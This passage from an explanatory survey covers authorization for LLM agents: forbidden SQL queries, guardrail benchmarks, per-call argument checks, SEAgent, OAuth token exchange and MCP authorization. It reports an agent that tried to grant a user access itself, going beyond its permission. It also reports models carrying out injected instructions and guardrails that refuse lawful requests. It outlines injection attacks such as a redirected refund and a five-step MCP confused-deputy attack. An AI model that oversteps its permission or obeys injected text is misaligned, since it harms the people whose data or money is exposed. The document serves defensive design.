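These are percentages of all cases, including those where the role had permission. About 65% of the BIRD cases should be refused, so GPT-5 wrote a forbidden query in up to one in six of those.

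Reasoning before answering seems to help, judging by the two versions of DeepSeek. But Fei and colleagues also found models that applied the rule correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a query that broke it. Violations became more common as questions required more tables. Neither extra training nor worked examples in the prompt helped much.

Fei and colleagues don't propose replacing the database's own check with a model. A properly configured database refuses the analyst's query even if the model doesn't. But the analyst then gets an error message, whereas a model that applied the rule correctly could have explained the refusal or found a permitted way to answer. Telling the model the rules is therefore worthwhile for improving the service, even if the developer doesn't rely on it for security.

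### The same refund, allowed and forbidden

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationPairs, a test that keeps the operation fixed and changes only the evidence that somebody authorized it. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. The test is designed to catch reviewers that prevent unauthorized refunds by blocking every refund, which makes them useless for handling authorized ones.

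The test has 50 such operations, each with two sets of evidence that allow it and two that forbid it. A guardrail (a model or filter that reviews an agent's actions before they run) reads the policy, the request and the evidence. If it approves, code carries out the operation in a simulated environment and checks the result.

Jing and colleagues kept 160 of the 200 cases for the final test. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model of moderate size, got all 160 right when allowed to reason first, and so did OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved some forbidden operations and rejected some permitted ones. Qwen3Guard approved 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it screens for harmful content, and an unauthorized refund contains none.

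A second part of the test uses 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, programs that decide access from formal rules. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly. It wrongly refused ten requests and wrongly approved one, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard did much worse, refusing 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allowed.

Newer models do seem to be better at applying access rules, but AuthorizationPairs and OrgAccess are too different for their scores to show how much better. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about the cause. Its benchmark covers many kinds of decision, including whether a user has inherited permission to act on a folder. On a mixed subset of groups of near-identical cases, GLM-5.3 got every case right in 81.5% of groups at its lowest reasoning effort and 93.5%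 at a higher one, though these figures aren't specific to permissions.

OpenFGA and Cedar supplied the correct answers for the 1,215 formal requests, so a company whose rules are already in one of those forms can run the program and get every decision right. Even a score of 99.1% is therefore a weak reason to let the model decide those requests. A model is more useful when the permission exists only in prose, such as an email in which a manager authorizes someone else to approve refunds.

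Attackers can also look for the requests a model gets wrong. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that if a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. AuthorizationPairs varies who gave a permission, what it covers and whether it is still active, and sometimes adds irrelevant evidence, but it does not include text written to deceive the reviewer. Even without an attacker, a reviewer with a perfect score on 80 forbidden operations could still have a failure rate of almost 4%, by the statistical reasoning Baig and colleagues applied to patient records.

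### Blocked requests and second opinions

A company that counts only blocked attacks can mistake a broken guardrail for a strict one. When Jing and colleagues asked for a decision and its reasons in a set format, with the models' usual reasoning stage switched off, Qwen3.5-27B returned no usable decision in 48 to 50 of the 160 cases, and Qwen3.5-9B in 117 to 124. Each failure stopped the operation, so it looked like a denial even though the model had not determined whether the operation was authorized.

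Forcing the output into the right format made every decision usable. Qwen3.5-27B then approved no forbidden operations in any of three runs, but it refused five or six of the 80 permitted ones each time. The smaller model approved up to six forbidden operations in a run.

On the formal requests, adding Safeguard as a second reviewer, so that both it and Qwen3.5-27B had to approve, removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. That might be acceptable for large bank transfers. At a support desk, it would probably lead staff to switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions, which Jing and colleagues mention as a danger of repeated false denials.

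### A permitted tool and an unapproved payee

If code checks the permission, it has to look at what each call contains. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes a capability gate, which controls which tools a model may call, from authorization of each call.

Suppose the online shop lets its assistant issue refunds. Customer 512 paid $40 for a kettle by card. The model, misled by something it has read, writes a call to refund $4,000 to somebody else's bank account. The system will make the payment if it checks only that the refund tool is on the assistant's list, the amount is a number and the account is text in the right format.

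Mellafe Zuvic examined whether three widely used sets of software would stop such a call. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are libraries for building applications on language models, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects models to Stripe's payment services. He identifies most of the versions he examined by commit, the label of a saved version of a project's code.

| Software | Version examined | What it checks by default |
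|---|---|---|
| LangChain | commit 00ad96c | The tool's name and, in common cases, the form of its arguments |
| LangGraph | commit bdb323e | The same |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | The tool's name |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | A list of allowed actions and the permissions of the Stripe key |

None of them authorized each call again, with its actual arguments, before running it. Stripe's restricted key might block the model from a whole category of operation, but within the permitted categories, the toolkit passed on the amount, customer and payment reference that the model had written.

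To confirm the finding in LangChain, he connected it to a simulated payment system and supplied a fixed tool call in place of a live model's output. LangChain ran the call, which changed the account that receives a merchant's money to the attacker's. He reports the same result for LlamaIndex. He based the Stripe finding on reading the public code and did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may carry out further checks.

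The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also wrote the remedy it recommends. He found that all three pieces of software work without an approval step or a permission check in the tool's own function, but he doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of them. Developers can add either safeguard, and Quarkslab wrote the check into the function for the patient portal.

That is a reasonable criticism of a default. A library can't include a rule for which payees a shop trusts, but it could refuse to run a tool that moves money until the developer has supplied one. A developer who forgot the rule would then find out the first time the tool ran, while testing it.

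### Checking the payee and the amount

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The tool appears in the operator's policy.
2. Each restricted argument, such as the account to be paid, is on a list of approved values.
3. Any payment amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call comes with a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice.

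ScopeGate refuses the call if anything goes wrong during the check. The policy must come from somewhere the model cannot write to or influence, because a misled model could otherwise add the attacker's account to the approved list.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which included look-alike characters in account names and misspelled tool names. An attacking model then had 40 attempts and was shown ScopeGate's reasons for refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In one control test, all ten legitimate calls passed, but ten is too few to estimate how often ScopeGate blocks legitimate calls.

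The prepared attacks had earlier exposed an error in ScopeGate itself. NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value that never tests as larger than anything, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets it through. The corrected rule accepts only amounts within the permitted range, which excludes NaN.

ScopeGate's rules are still too general for the shop's refunds. A ceiling of $200 would stop the $4,000 payment but would allow $200 back on a $40 kettle. A list of approved accounts works for a merchant with one bank account, but every customer of the shop has a different card. The shop needs limits that depend on the order, which its refund function can look up:

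```
issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.customer != session.user_id:
        refuse
    if not (0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded):
        refuse
    refund(order.original_card, amount)
```

The model cannot choose the payee here, just as it could not choose the destination in the safer version of Instagram's recovery tool. But it can still refund a kettle that the customer hasn't returned. To prevent that, the shop would also have to check its returns record.

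How much these checks matter in practice depends partly on the model. In a companion test, Mellafe Zuvic disguised injected instructions as a necessary part of the task. On average, fifteen leading models attempted the unauthorized action in 19% of trials, and twelve cheaper ones in 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it and GPT-4o mini always did. A company would be tempted to use the cheaper models for a busy support chat, though Mellafe Zuvic has no data on which models companies run.

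### SEAgent: labels, a record and a rule

In the ServiceNow ticket attack, the administrator was entitled to make every call and only the source of the instruction was wrong, so checking the arguments of each call separately would not have stopped it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which is designed to track where instructions and data come from.

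Ji and colleagues use a smart home to illustrate the problem. Guests may leave messages for the owner but may not open the front door, while the owner's assistant can both read the messages and open the door. A guest leaves a message that tells the assistant to let him in. SEAgent would handle a case like this in four steps, although the particular labels and rule here are illustrative:

1. Before the system runs, a developer labels every agent, tool and searchable database with its security attributes. The message reader gets the label "returns text from guests", and the door control gets "sensitive physical action".
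2. The developer writes rules about which paths information may take. One might require the owner's approval whenever guest text comes before a sensitive physical action.
3. As the system runs, SEAgent records the owner's request, each tool result and each message between agents in a graph, whose links show what led to what. It also keeps track of relevant context from earlier rounds of the conversation.
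4. When the model asks to open the door, SEAgent compares the path leading to that call with the rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the owner.

This is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that neither the user nor the agents can waive at runtime. No model is involved in the decision, so a cleverly worded message cannot change how SEAgent applies the rule.

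SEAgent reduced the attack success rate to 0% in Ji and colleagues' tests, which included the established benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The attacks came through tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and messages from one agent to another. Agents running under SEAgent succeeded at ordinary tasks about as often as unprotected ones. Ji and colleagues describe its false alarm rate as very low in most scenarios. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in its own compartment, lowered task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases when a task involved several tools.

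In tests with several agents, response times with SEAgent were similar to those without protection, while the agents used over 38% less text and met up to 10.7% more of their goals. A security check would not normally improve an agent's work. The most likely explanation is that SEAgent selects which earlier context the agents receive, so they process less irrelevant text.

The 0% was measured on fixed sets of attacks, with rules the researchers wrote. For SEAgent, they also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns strangers' text, the rule about guests' messages won't apply to it.

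### A wider meaning of escalation

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation differently from most of the sources discussed so far. If T(q) is the smallest set of actions needed to carry out the user's request q, then an agent escalates when it takes an action a such that

a ∉ T(q).

This condition doesn't depend on the user's rights. If the homeowner asks for her messages and the assistant opens her front door, that counts as escalation, even though she may open the door herself. Under the confused-deputy test from Siu and colleagues, there is a violation only if the guest counts as the user.

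The wider definition covers the ServiceNow ticket, the Supabase keys and EchoLeak without anyone having to settle whose rights to apply. It also covers harmless excess, such as an assistant reading three emails when one would have been enough. If a company reported every such action as privilege escalation, the serious cases would be hard to find.

In practice nobody can calculate T(q) for an arbitrary request, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge by calling the set "oracle-defined". SEAgent instead enforces rules about labelled paths, which catch many actions outside T(q) but not all of them. If the assistant read the owner's bank statement for no reason, and nothing from a guest had led it there, the rule in the example wouldn't catch it.

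### Hiding tools until they are needed

A developer can also try to approximate the smallest set of actions beforehand by giving the model only the tools its current step requires. For example, OWASP's email assistant would not have a "send" tool while summarizing.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a description of what it requires and what it produces, which lets ordinary code work out a route from the current state to the goal. Each tool also has a risk level and, if it is risky, a list of facts that must be established before the model may see it. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. The visible tools at each step are

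V = {t ∈ F : risk(t) is low, or A(t) ⊆ s},

where F is the set of tools that could come next on the route, A(t) is the set of facts that tool t requires as authorization, and s is the set of facts established so far.

The experiments used 182 invented tasks and about 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. The main test replaced the language model with a simple program that followed every injected instruction it could, which is the worst case for the defense.

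| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Injections that worked |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| Ten that match the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run at this point | 100% | 75% |
| Only the next on the route, ignoring risk | 100% | 25% |
| Next on the route, with the authorization rule | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with the risk penalty set too low | 89% | 0% |

The last row shows how a badly chosen setting can make tasks fail. The code picks the route with the lowest score, adding 1 for each step and a penalty of λ × 4 for each high-risk tool. With λ at 0.5, a single step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is lower than the 4 for a safe route of four steps. The code chooses this shortcut, but nobody has authorized it, so the code cannot continue. Half of the tasks that needed a risky action failed for this reason. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores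 9, so the code takes the safe route and the task succeeds.

Seven commercially hosted language models, including Claude Opus 4, gave the same result as the simple program. Every model called the dangerous tool in exactly 25% of trials when the filter ignored risk, and none called it when the filter used the authorization rule. These identical results suggest that the test measured the filter more than the models. Where a provider allowed it, the test forced the model to choose one of the visible tools, and the filter may have left it little choice. The authorization rule increased the text each model processed by about 17%, from 2,101 tokens per task to 2,456 on average (a token is a word or part of a word).

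The recommended setting thus caused no measured drop in completed tasks, but the tasks suited the method. The people who wrote them knew what every tool required and produced, and each task had a definite goal. A request to sort out a billing problem has no such goal, and if the code plans the wrong steps, it will hide a tool that the task needs.

The method also doesn't solve the payee problem, because it doesn't examine arguments. Suppose a user asks the assistant to reply to Dana's email about the budget. Once the recipient is confirmed, the "send" tool becomes visible, and an instruction in Dana's email could still get the model to enter a different address. Iyer and Suresh Babu acknowledge that they don't prevent this. A developer who hides unneeded tools still has to check the arguments of the visible ones.

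Their test is also lenient about authorization, because reading a file counts as approval to delete it. Iyer and Suresh Babu require such facts to come from verified data or an explicit user action, never from a document's text, because the defense fails if an attacker can forge them. But opening a file is poor evidence that its owner wants to delete it, so a real product should get that approval from the owner.

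### Who writes the rules

ScopeGate, SEAgent and causal gating apply their rules reliably, but somebody has to write those rules. Even labelling tools takes judgment. The two people who labelled the tools in Iyer and Suresh Babu's test disagreed over whether writing a draft email carries any risk, and whether moving a calendar event is a serious action when the event is a legal deadline. They settled disagreements by choosing the higher-risk label. Jing and colleagues' three security experts had the policy and all the evidence in front of them, and still disagreed in 14 of 200 cases about whether the operation was allowed.

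A company can write those rules in advance, but rules that depend on the task are harder to write. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language to work from, so the necessary permissions are unknown until the user types it.

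In one example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, "that we're done". The agent needs to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and it should have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser. A person can work out these permissions in a few seconds, but writing them down for every request would be tedious. The request is also ambiguous, because some users would expect the agent to close the issue as well.

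Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs to read the discussion but no longer to write. Clearing its context and restarting with new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If it keeps the context, whatever decides the new permissions may read strangers' comments, which could include requests for more access. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem.

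A model could write the access rules, and recent work shows that models can at least get the form right. *Reparo* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts an application's access policies from its code repository. A validator checks each draft, and the model repairs any errors the validator finds. After repair, the validator accepted 99% to 100% of the policies, but it could also accept a policy that let every visitor delete every record. The study therefore also compares the policies' decisions on test requests with independently generated answers, a measure that matters more for security.

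Reparo also works from a finished program, which a one-off request to an agent doesn't provide. It could help a company write the standing rules for its tools, but someone would still have to work out what issue 745 requires.

Developers and administrators could write the standing rules, such as which customers' orders a person may see and where a refund may go. A model could then propose narrower permissions for each task after reading the user's request but no outside content. These would be the third term in Oso's formula, the permissions the task requires, and the agent would get only those that the standing rules also allow.

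A mistake by the model then has limited consequences. If it proposes too many permissions, the standing rules still restrict the agent, and if it proposes too few, the agent has to stop and ask. In the GitLab example, the agent would post the comment and then ask whether to close the issue, and the user would grant the missing permission with a click.

That arrangement gives the model a task the tests suggest it can do fairly well, without making it the only barrier to another person's data. It works best when the missing permissions are few and easy to describe. A user who asks an agent to reorganize a whole project could face dozens of questions and would be tempted to approve everything at the start.

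## Passing the user's identity and a narrower permission to the agent

When a user clicks to grant an agent a permission, the service that has to enforce it may belong to another team or company. That service has no session for the user and no record of the click, so the agent's application has to send it evidence, usually an access token, of who the user is and what the agent may do for her.

### What an access token contains

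An access token is a statement of who may do what at which service, and until when. In OAuth, a login system called the authorization server issues it. One common kind is a short text with named fields and a digital signature. Simplified, and with invented names, it might contain:

```
issuer:    login.company.example
subject:   emily
audience:  dashboards.company.example
expires:   14:05
scope:     dashboards.read
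```

The audience is the service that should accept the token, and the scope is a label for a permission. When a request arrives, the service uses the issuer's published key to check the signature, then checks that the token names this service, has not expired and covers the request. If somebody changes "emily" to "administrator", the signature no longer matches. Other tokens are random strings, and the service queries the authorization server to find out what they represent.

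Most services accept a token from whoever presents it, as they do a session cookie, so anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires. The application's code attaches the token to each request, so the model's input never needs to include it. Injected text can't make a model repeat a token that isn't in its input.

### One request, from login to log entry

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, follows a single request from a hypothetical employee, Emily. She has a customer review tomorrow and asks the company's assistant for permission to view the Acme usage dashboard. In Vuppala's design, the request goes through these steps:

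1. The server takes Emily's identity from her session and matches it to her account in the analytics application.
2. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalog that lists only what Emily may discover. If two dashboards match, it asks her to choose. From then on, the software uses the dashboard's fixed identifier instead of its name.
3. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may ask for viewing access.
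4. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This permission expires if the assistant doesn't use it.
5. The request system compares the submission with that record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number. If the number gets lost on the way, a retry returns the same number and creates no second request.
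6. The designated approver agrees. A separate provisioning service reads the details from the record, not from anything the assistant wrote. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, then asks the application to grant access.
7. The assistant checks what Emily's account can now open, and sends her the link if the dashboard is available.

While the request is waiting, Emily tells the assistant that the owner is out and asks it to just give her access. The assistant tries to change the permission. The application refuses because the assistant's connection can check access, but only the provisioning service can change it. The refusal is linked to Emily's request in a log that the assistant cannot edit.

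Vuppala based this moment on a real test, in which an agent tried to grant access itself after a tester mentioned an absent owner and a deadline. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but the design doesn't depend on that, because the application refuses the call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning prompted it.

The assistant is only permitted to submit one form. If it had used a shared administrator account, Emily would have received what she asked for without the wait the company requires.

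### Appearing as the user or acting for her

In the fifth step, the assistant could submit to the request system under any of several identities. If it uses a shared administrator account, the system can check only that the caller has the administrator's key, and the log records the action as an administrator's, without mentioning Emily.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describe two better arrangements. In impersonation, the assistant gets a token that names only Emily, and the receiving service treats the assistant as Emily. In delegation, the token names both:

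```
issuer:    login.company.example
subject:   emily
actor:     company-assistant
audience:  requests.company.example
expires:   14:05
```

To obtain this token, the application sends the authorization server one token that represents Emily and another that represents the assistant. It can also name the service it wants to call. The authorization server checks both tokens and issues a new one. Emily's token can include a field, may_act, that names who may act for her, so the authorization server can refuse an unapproved agent that presents her token.

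The authorization server can limit an impersonation token to certain permissions, a few minutes or a single use, but the service still can't apply a rule to agents alone, because an impersonating agent appears as the user. This would make little difference for Emily, because neither she nor an assistant that appeared as her could grant her access. But if an administrator asked the assistant to "just give her access", an impersonating assistant with the administrator's full rights would succeed. A delegation token would identify the assistant as the caller, so the application could refuse.

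A browser agent that uses its user's cookies impersonates her with all the permissions of her logged-in session. If a shop issued delegation tokens, it could recognize an agent and restrict it without relying on a user-agent string.

Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the new one from the exchange. If Emily leaves the company at 14:01 and it cancels her original token, the assistant's token may still work until 14:05. This is a good reason to give new tokens short lifetimes. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

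### One action on one dashboard

The delegation token above identifies the parties but doesn't limit the assistant to Emily's dashboard. A scope such as "requests.submit" would narrow it somewhat but would still cover every dashboard in the company. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, another IETF standard, address this limitation. They point out that scopes work for "read the user's profile" but not for "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their solution is a structured field, authorization_details, which in Emily's case might look like this:

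```
subject:   emily
actor:     company-assistant
audience:  requests.company.example
expires:   14:05
authorization_details:
    type:        dashboard_access_request
    actions:     submit
    identifier:  acme-usage-7731
    level:       view
```

If a misled model now writes a request for the finance dashboard, the request system can see that the identifier doesn't match and refuse. The service can allow only calls in

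Allowed(emily) ∩ Allowed(assistant) ∩ Details(token).

These are the three terms of Oso's formula (the user's permissions, the model's and the task's), and the token gives the service what it needs to work out each one. Neither standard makes the service apply the formula, so the service's developers have to write that check.

Developers also have to be careful when they combine permissions in one entry, because under the standard an entry covers every combination of the values it lists. An entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. If the agent only needs to read contacts and write photos, the developer should send two entries, one for each permission. The authorization server must reject an entry with fields it does not recognize, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

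One of the standard's examples would suit the doctor who treats 400 patients. An application requests access to read a medical record without specifying which one. The user, not the model, then picks the record on a screen shown by the authorization server, which adds the identifier, patient-541235, to the token.

A narrow token gives little protection if the agent's software also holds the broad token from which the authorization server derived it. A model that can trigger a token exchange could then request a token for a different dashboard. To prevent this, the authorization server has to tie each narrow token to something Emily approved, or a separate program has to keep her original token out of the agent's reach.

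The table compares the arrangements for the assistant's submission.

| How the assistant calls | What the request system can check | What its log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared administrator account | That the caller has the account's key | An administrator made a request |
| Impersonation | Emily's permissions and any limits in the token | Emily made a request |
| Delegation | Emily's permissions, the assistant's and any limits in the token | The assistant made a request for Emily |
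| Delegation with one named action | The same, and whether the call matches the action and dashboard | The assistant used Emily's permission to request view access to dashboard 7731 |

### When one agent calls another

If the assistant passes work to a second agent, the authorization server can issue a token that names the second agent as the current actor and lists the assistant as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues allow a token to list any number of earlier actors, but only for information. A service must decide access from the token's main fields and the current actor.

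In the ServiceNow ticket attack, such a token could have recorded that the categorizing agent had passed work to the Record Management agent. Under the standard, the platform could not have used that history to refuse the request, so it would have had to limit the second agent itself. The employee who wrote the malicious ticket would not have appeared in the token, because a token records who gave authority to whom, and he influenced the agents through his text without delegating any authority.

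### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

MCP, the standard through which Cursor reached Supabase's database, has its own authorization rules, which build on OAuth. The newest version dates from July 28, 2026. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and the rules cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the client should take its credentials from the machine's environment. For a web server that uses authorization, the sequence is roughly this:

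1. The client, such as Cursor, contacts the MCP server without a token.
2. The server refuses and should name the scope the request needs, such as files:read.
3. The client sends the user to the authorization server and specifies which MCP server the token is for.
4. The user approves, and the client attaches the new token to every request.
5. The MCP server checks that the authorization server issued the token for it, and rejects any other.
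6. If a later request needs more, such as files:write, the server refuses again and names the missing scope. The client can then ask for a broader token.

An agent can therefore start with little and ask for more when a task requires it. But its permissions tend to accumulate, because the client should ask for the new scope together with everything it requested before. If S₀ is the first set of scopes and C₁ to Cₖ are those named in later refusals, the client ends up asking for

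Sₖ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ.

This spares the user repeated questions, but an assistant that needed to write one file in the morning may still be able to write files in the afternoon, when it reads a stranger's document. Protecting against injection requires removing permissions instead, as when a database connection loses access after returning a customer's text. The rule is a recommendation, so a client could drop scopes when the task that needed them ends.

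An MCP server often has to call another service, such as a company's file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the MCP server to pass on the token it received from the client. The MCP server must instead use a separate token from the authorization server that protects the file store. If it passed on the client's token, the file store's log could attribute the request to the wrong caller, and an attacker who broke into one service could reuse tokens found there at other services. Token exchange can supply the separate token when the authorization server supports it. The one-minute token in the IETF standard is for this kind of call, from a front-end service to a back-end one.

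### MCP's confused deputy

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for an attack that needs no language model. The deputy is a proxy, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service and uses a single identity there for all of them. Suppose that a user's files are on the outside service:

1. The user connects to her files through the proxy and agrees on the outside service's consent screen. Her browser keeps a cookie recording that she has approved the proxy.
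2. An attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives his own web address for replies.
3. He sends the user a link that starts a new connection for his client.
4. She clicks it. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends a one-time code to the attacker's address. He trades it for a token and can then reach her files as though he were the user.

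The user approved the proxy for her own client, and the proxy used that approval for the attacker's client. Hardy's compiler had much the same flaw, since it also couldn't track whose authority it was using. The proxy must therefore show its own consent page for each new client, with the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the reply. The July version discourages the automatic registration the attacker used in the second step, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable.

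None of these rules would have prevented the theft in the Supabase demonstration, because a correctly issued token for the developer would still have allowed the query for the keys.

### A shopping cart number in a tool call

The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier called a handle. The client returns the handle as an ordinary tool argument, so the model may write it. If the server took the handle as proof of who was calling, it would repeat the patient portal's mistake, and anyone who guessed a cart's handle could open another customer's cart.

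MCP's guidance forbids servers to treat a handle this way. It recommends storing each item under a key that combines the handle with the user ID from the verified token. When customer 512's assistant asks for cart 88, the server looks up 512:88. The model supplies only the cart number, so it cannot make the server look up another customer's cart, such as 513:88.

The protocol can't ensure that developers do this. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July version moves enforcement from the protocol to companies' own services and developers. He seems to be right about handles, since a server that skips the check will work normally until somebody tries another customer's number.

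### What Emily meant, and whether she agreed

A token can specify "view dashboard 7731", but it can't show whether Emily meant that dashboard or one with a similar name. It also can't show whether the request came from her or from a document the assistant had read. The company still has to decide what Emily may delegate, because neither OAuth standard defines that.

Emily's confirmation is meant to deal with the first two problems, but the assistant can approve its own request if it operates her browser or can call the function behind the "confirm" button. The record would then show an approval from her session that no person gave. Such an approval provides no protection, because whatever misled the model into making the request will probably lead it to approve the request too. BodySnatcher's attacker similarly answered the agent's question himself with "Please proceed".

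Vuppala thinks a logged-in session is enough confirmation for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey or a biometric check that a live person is present. A passkey is a login key on a phone or computer that typically works only after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The passkey is probably safer than the biometric check, because attackers on Instagram reportedly passed an identity check with AI-generated video.

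The user's approval also has to cover the specific terms of the action. Proof, an identity company, sells a wallet in which the user approves a payment on her device, according to the company announcement in PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*. The wallet signs the terms, and the signature fails if the agent then changes the amount or the recipient. The signature protects only the terms that were signed, so for a purchase those terms have to include the delivery address.

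The user has to see the same terms that the service will enforce. If the model writes the description on the approval screen, it could describe one request and submit another. Under Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard, the authorization server has to show the user the full set of permissions requested, and it can generate that description from the request's structured fields. A user who approves the request with a fingerprint still may not have read the description.

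### Standards in progress

The two OAuth standards predate today's agents, and people who use them have found gaps. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't represent delegated agents consistently across token types, so companies use their own conventions. He proposes a common format that distinguishes the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the agent using it, and that labels what type of actor the agent is. The document is an individual's draft, not an adopted IETF standard, and the April 30 version was due to expire on November 1, 2026.

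An application that requests a narrow permission through authorization_details has no standard way to find out which types and fields a service accepts, so the parties have to agree on them privately. Another draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), proposes that applications be able to look up these types and fields, and that a service reply with what is missing when a request has too little detail. This could matter a lot for an agent that meets a new service during a task, because nobody will have made a private agreement beforehand.

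The US standards agency NIST has proposed principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* summarizes them as separate identities for agents, limited permissions and human oversight of sensitive operations. Vuppala cites another principle, that the software choosing an agent's next step should not also rule on whether that step is permitted. His dashboard design follows it by letting only the provisioning service change access. The proposals state aims but don't specify how a token should express them.

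MCP's maintainers also consider the subject unfinished. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organizations among the priorities for coming versions. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements in the July version and finds no fundamentally new authorization concept among them.

Companies can already use the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog describes as stable. The company's login system grants access to MCP servers, and employees find them connected at their first login without having to approve each one. This prevents employees from approving servers they know nothing about, but one overly broad grant by an administrator can reach the whole staff, as with shared folders in Microsoft 365.

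### How much of this is in use

MCP itself is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building on it, four times the number at the start of the year. Kale writes that all four main kits supported the July version on the day it was released, and that Cloudflare's customers Sentry and Linear adopted it right away.

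None of this shows how many servers check tokens properly. Downloads include automated ones, and a server can use MCP without any authorization. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that developers still widely skip two required steps: naming the target server when requesting a token, and checking the audience when one arrives. The first has been mandatory since June 2025. WorkOS gives no count and would gain if developers worried, but the claim is plausible because an application works without either step until someone attacks it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authorization rules four times*, also warns that older servers may not have kept up.

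The July version adds labels to each request that let a company's gateway authorize a tool call before it reaches the server, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT. But if the gateway checks only the tool's name, this is another of Mellafe Zuvic's capability gates, and the server still has to check where a refund is going.

Products that combine narrow tokens with human approval reached the market in autumn 2026. Hypr says its AgentPass starts each agent with no permissions, keeps the real credentials in a gateway and gives the agent short-lived tokens for particular tools. It says a human supervisor must approve sensitive operations with a passkey. Proof says its wallet works with assistants including Meta's Muse, ChatGPT and Claude. Proof's system needs the website to ask for the signed approval, and a shop that ignores the signature will treat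 the agent's order like any other.
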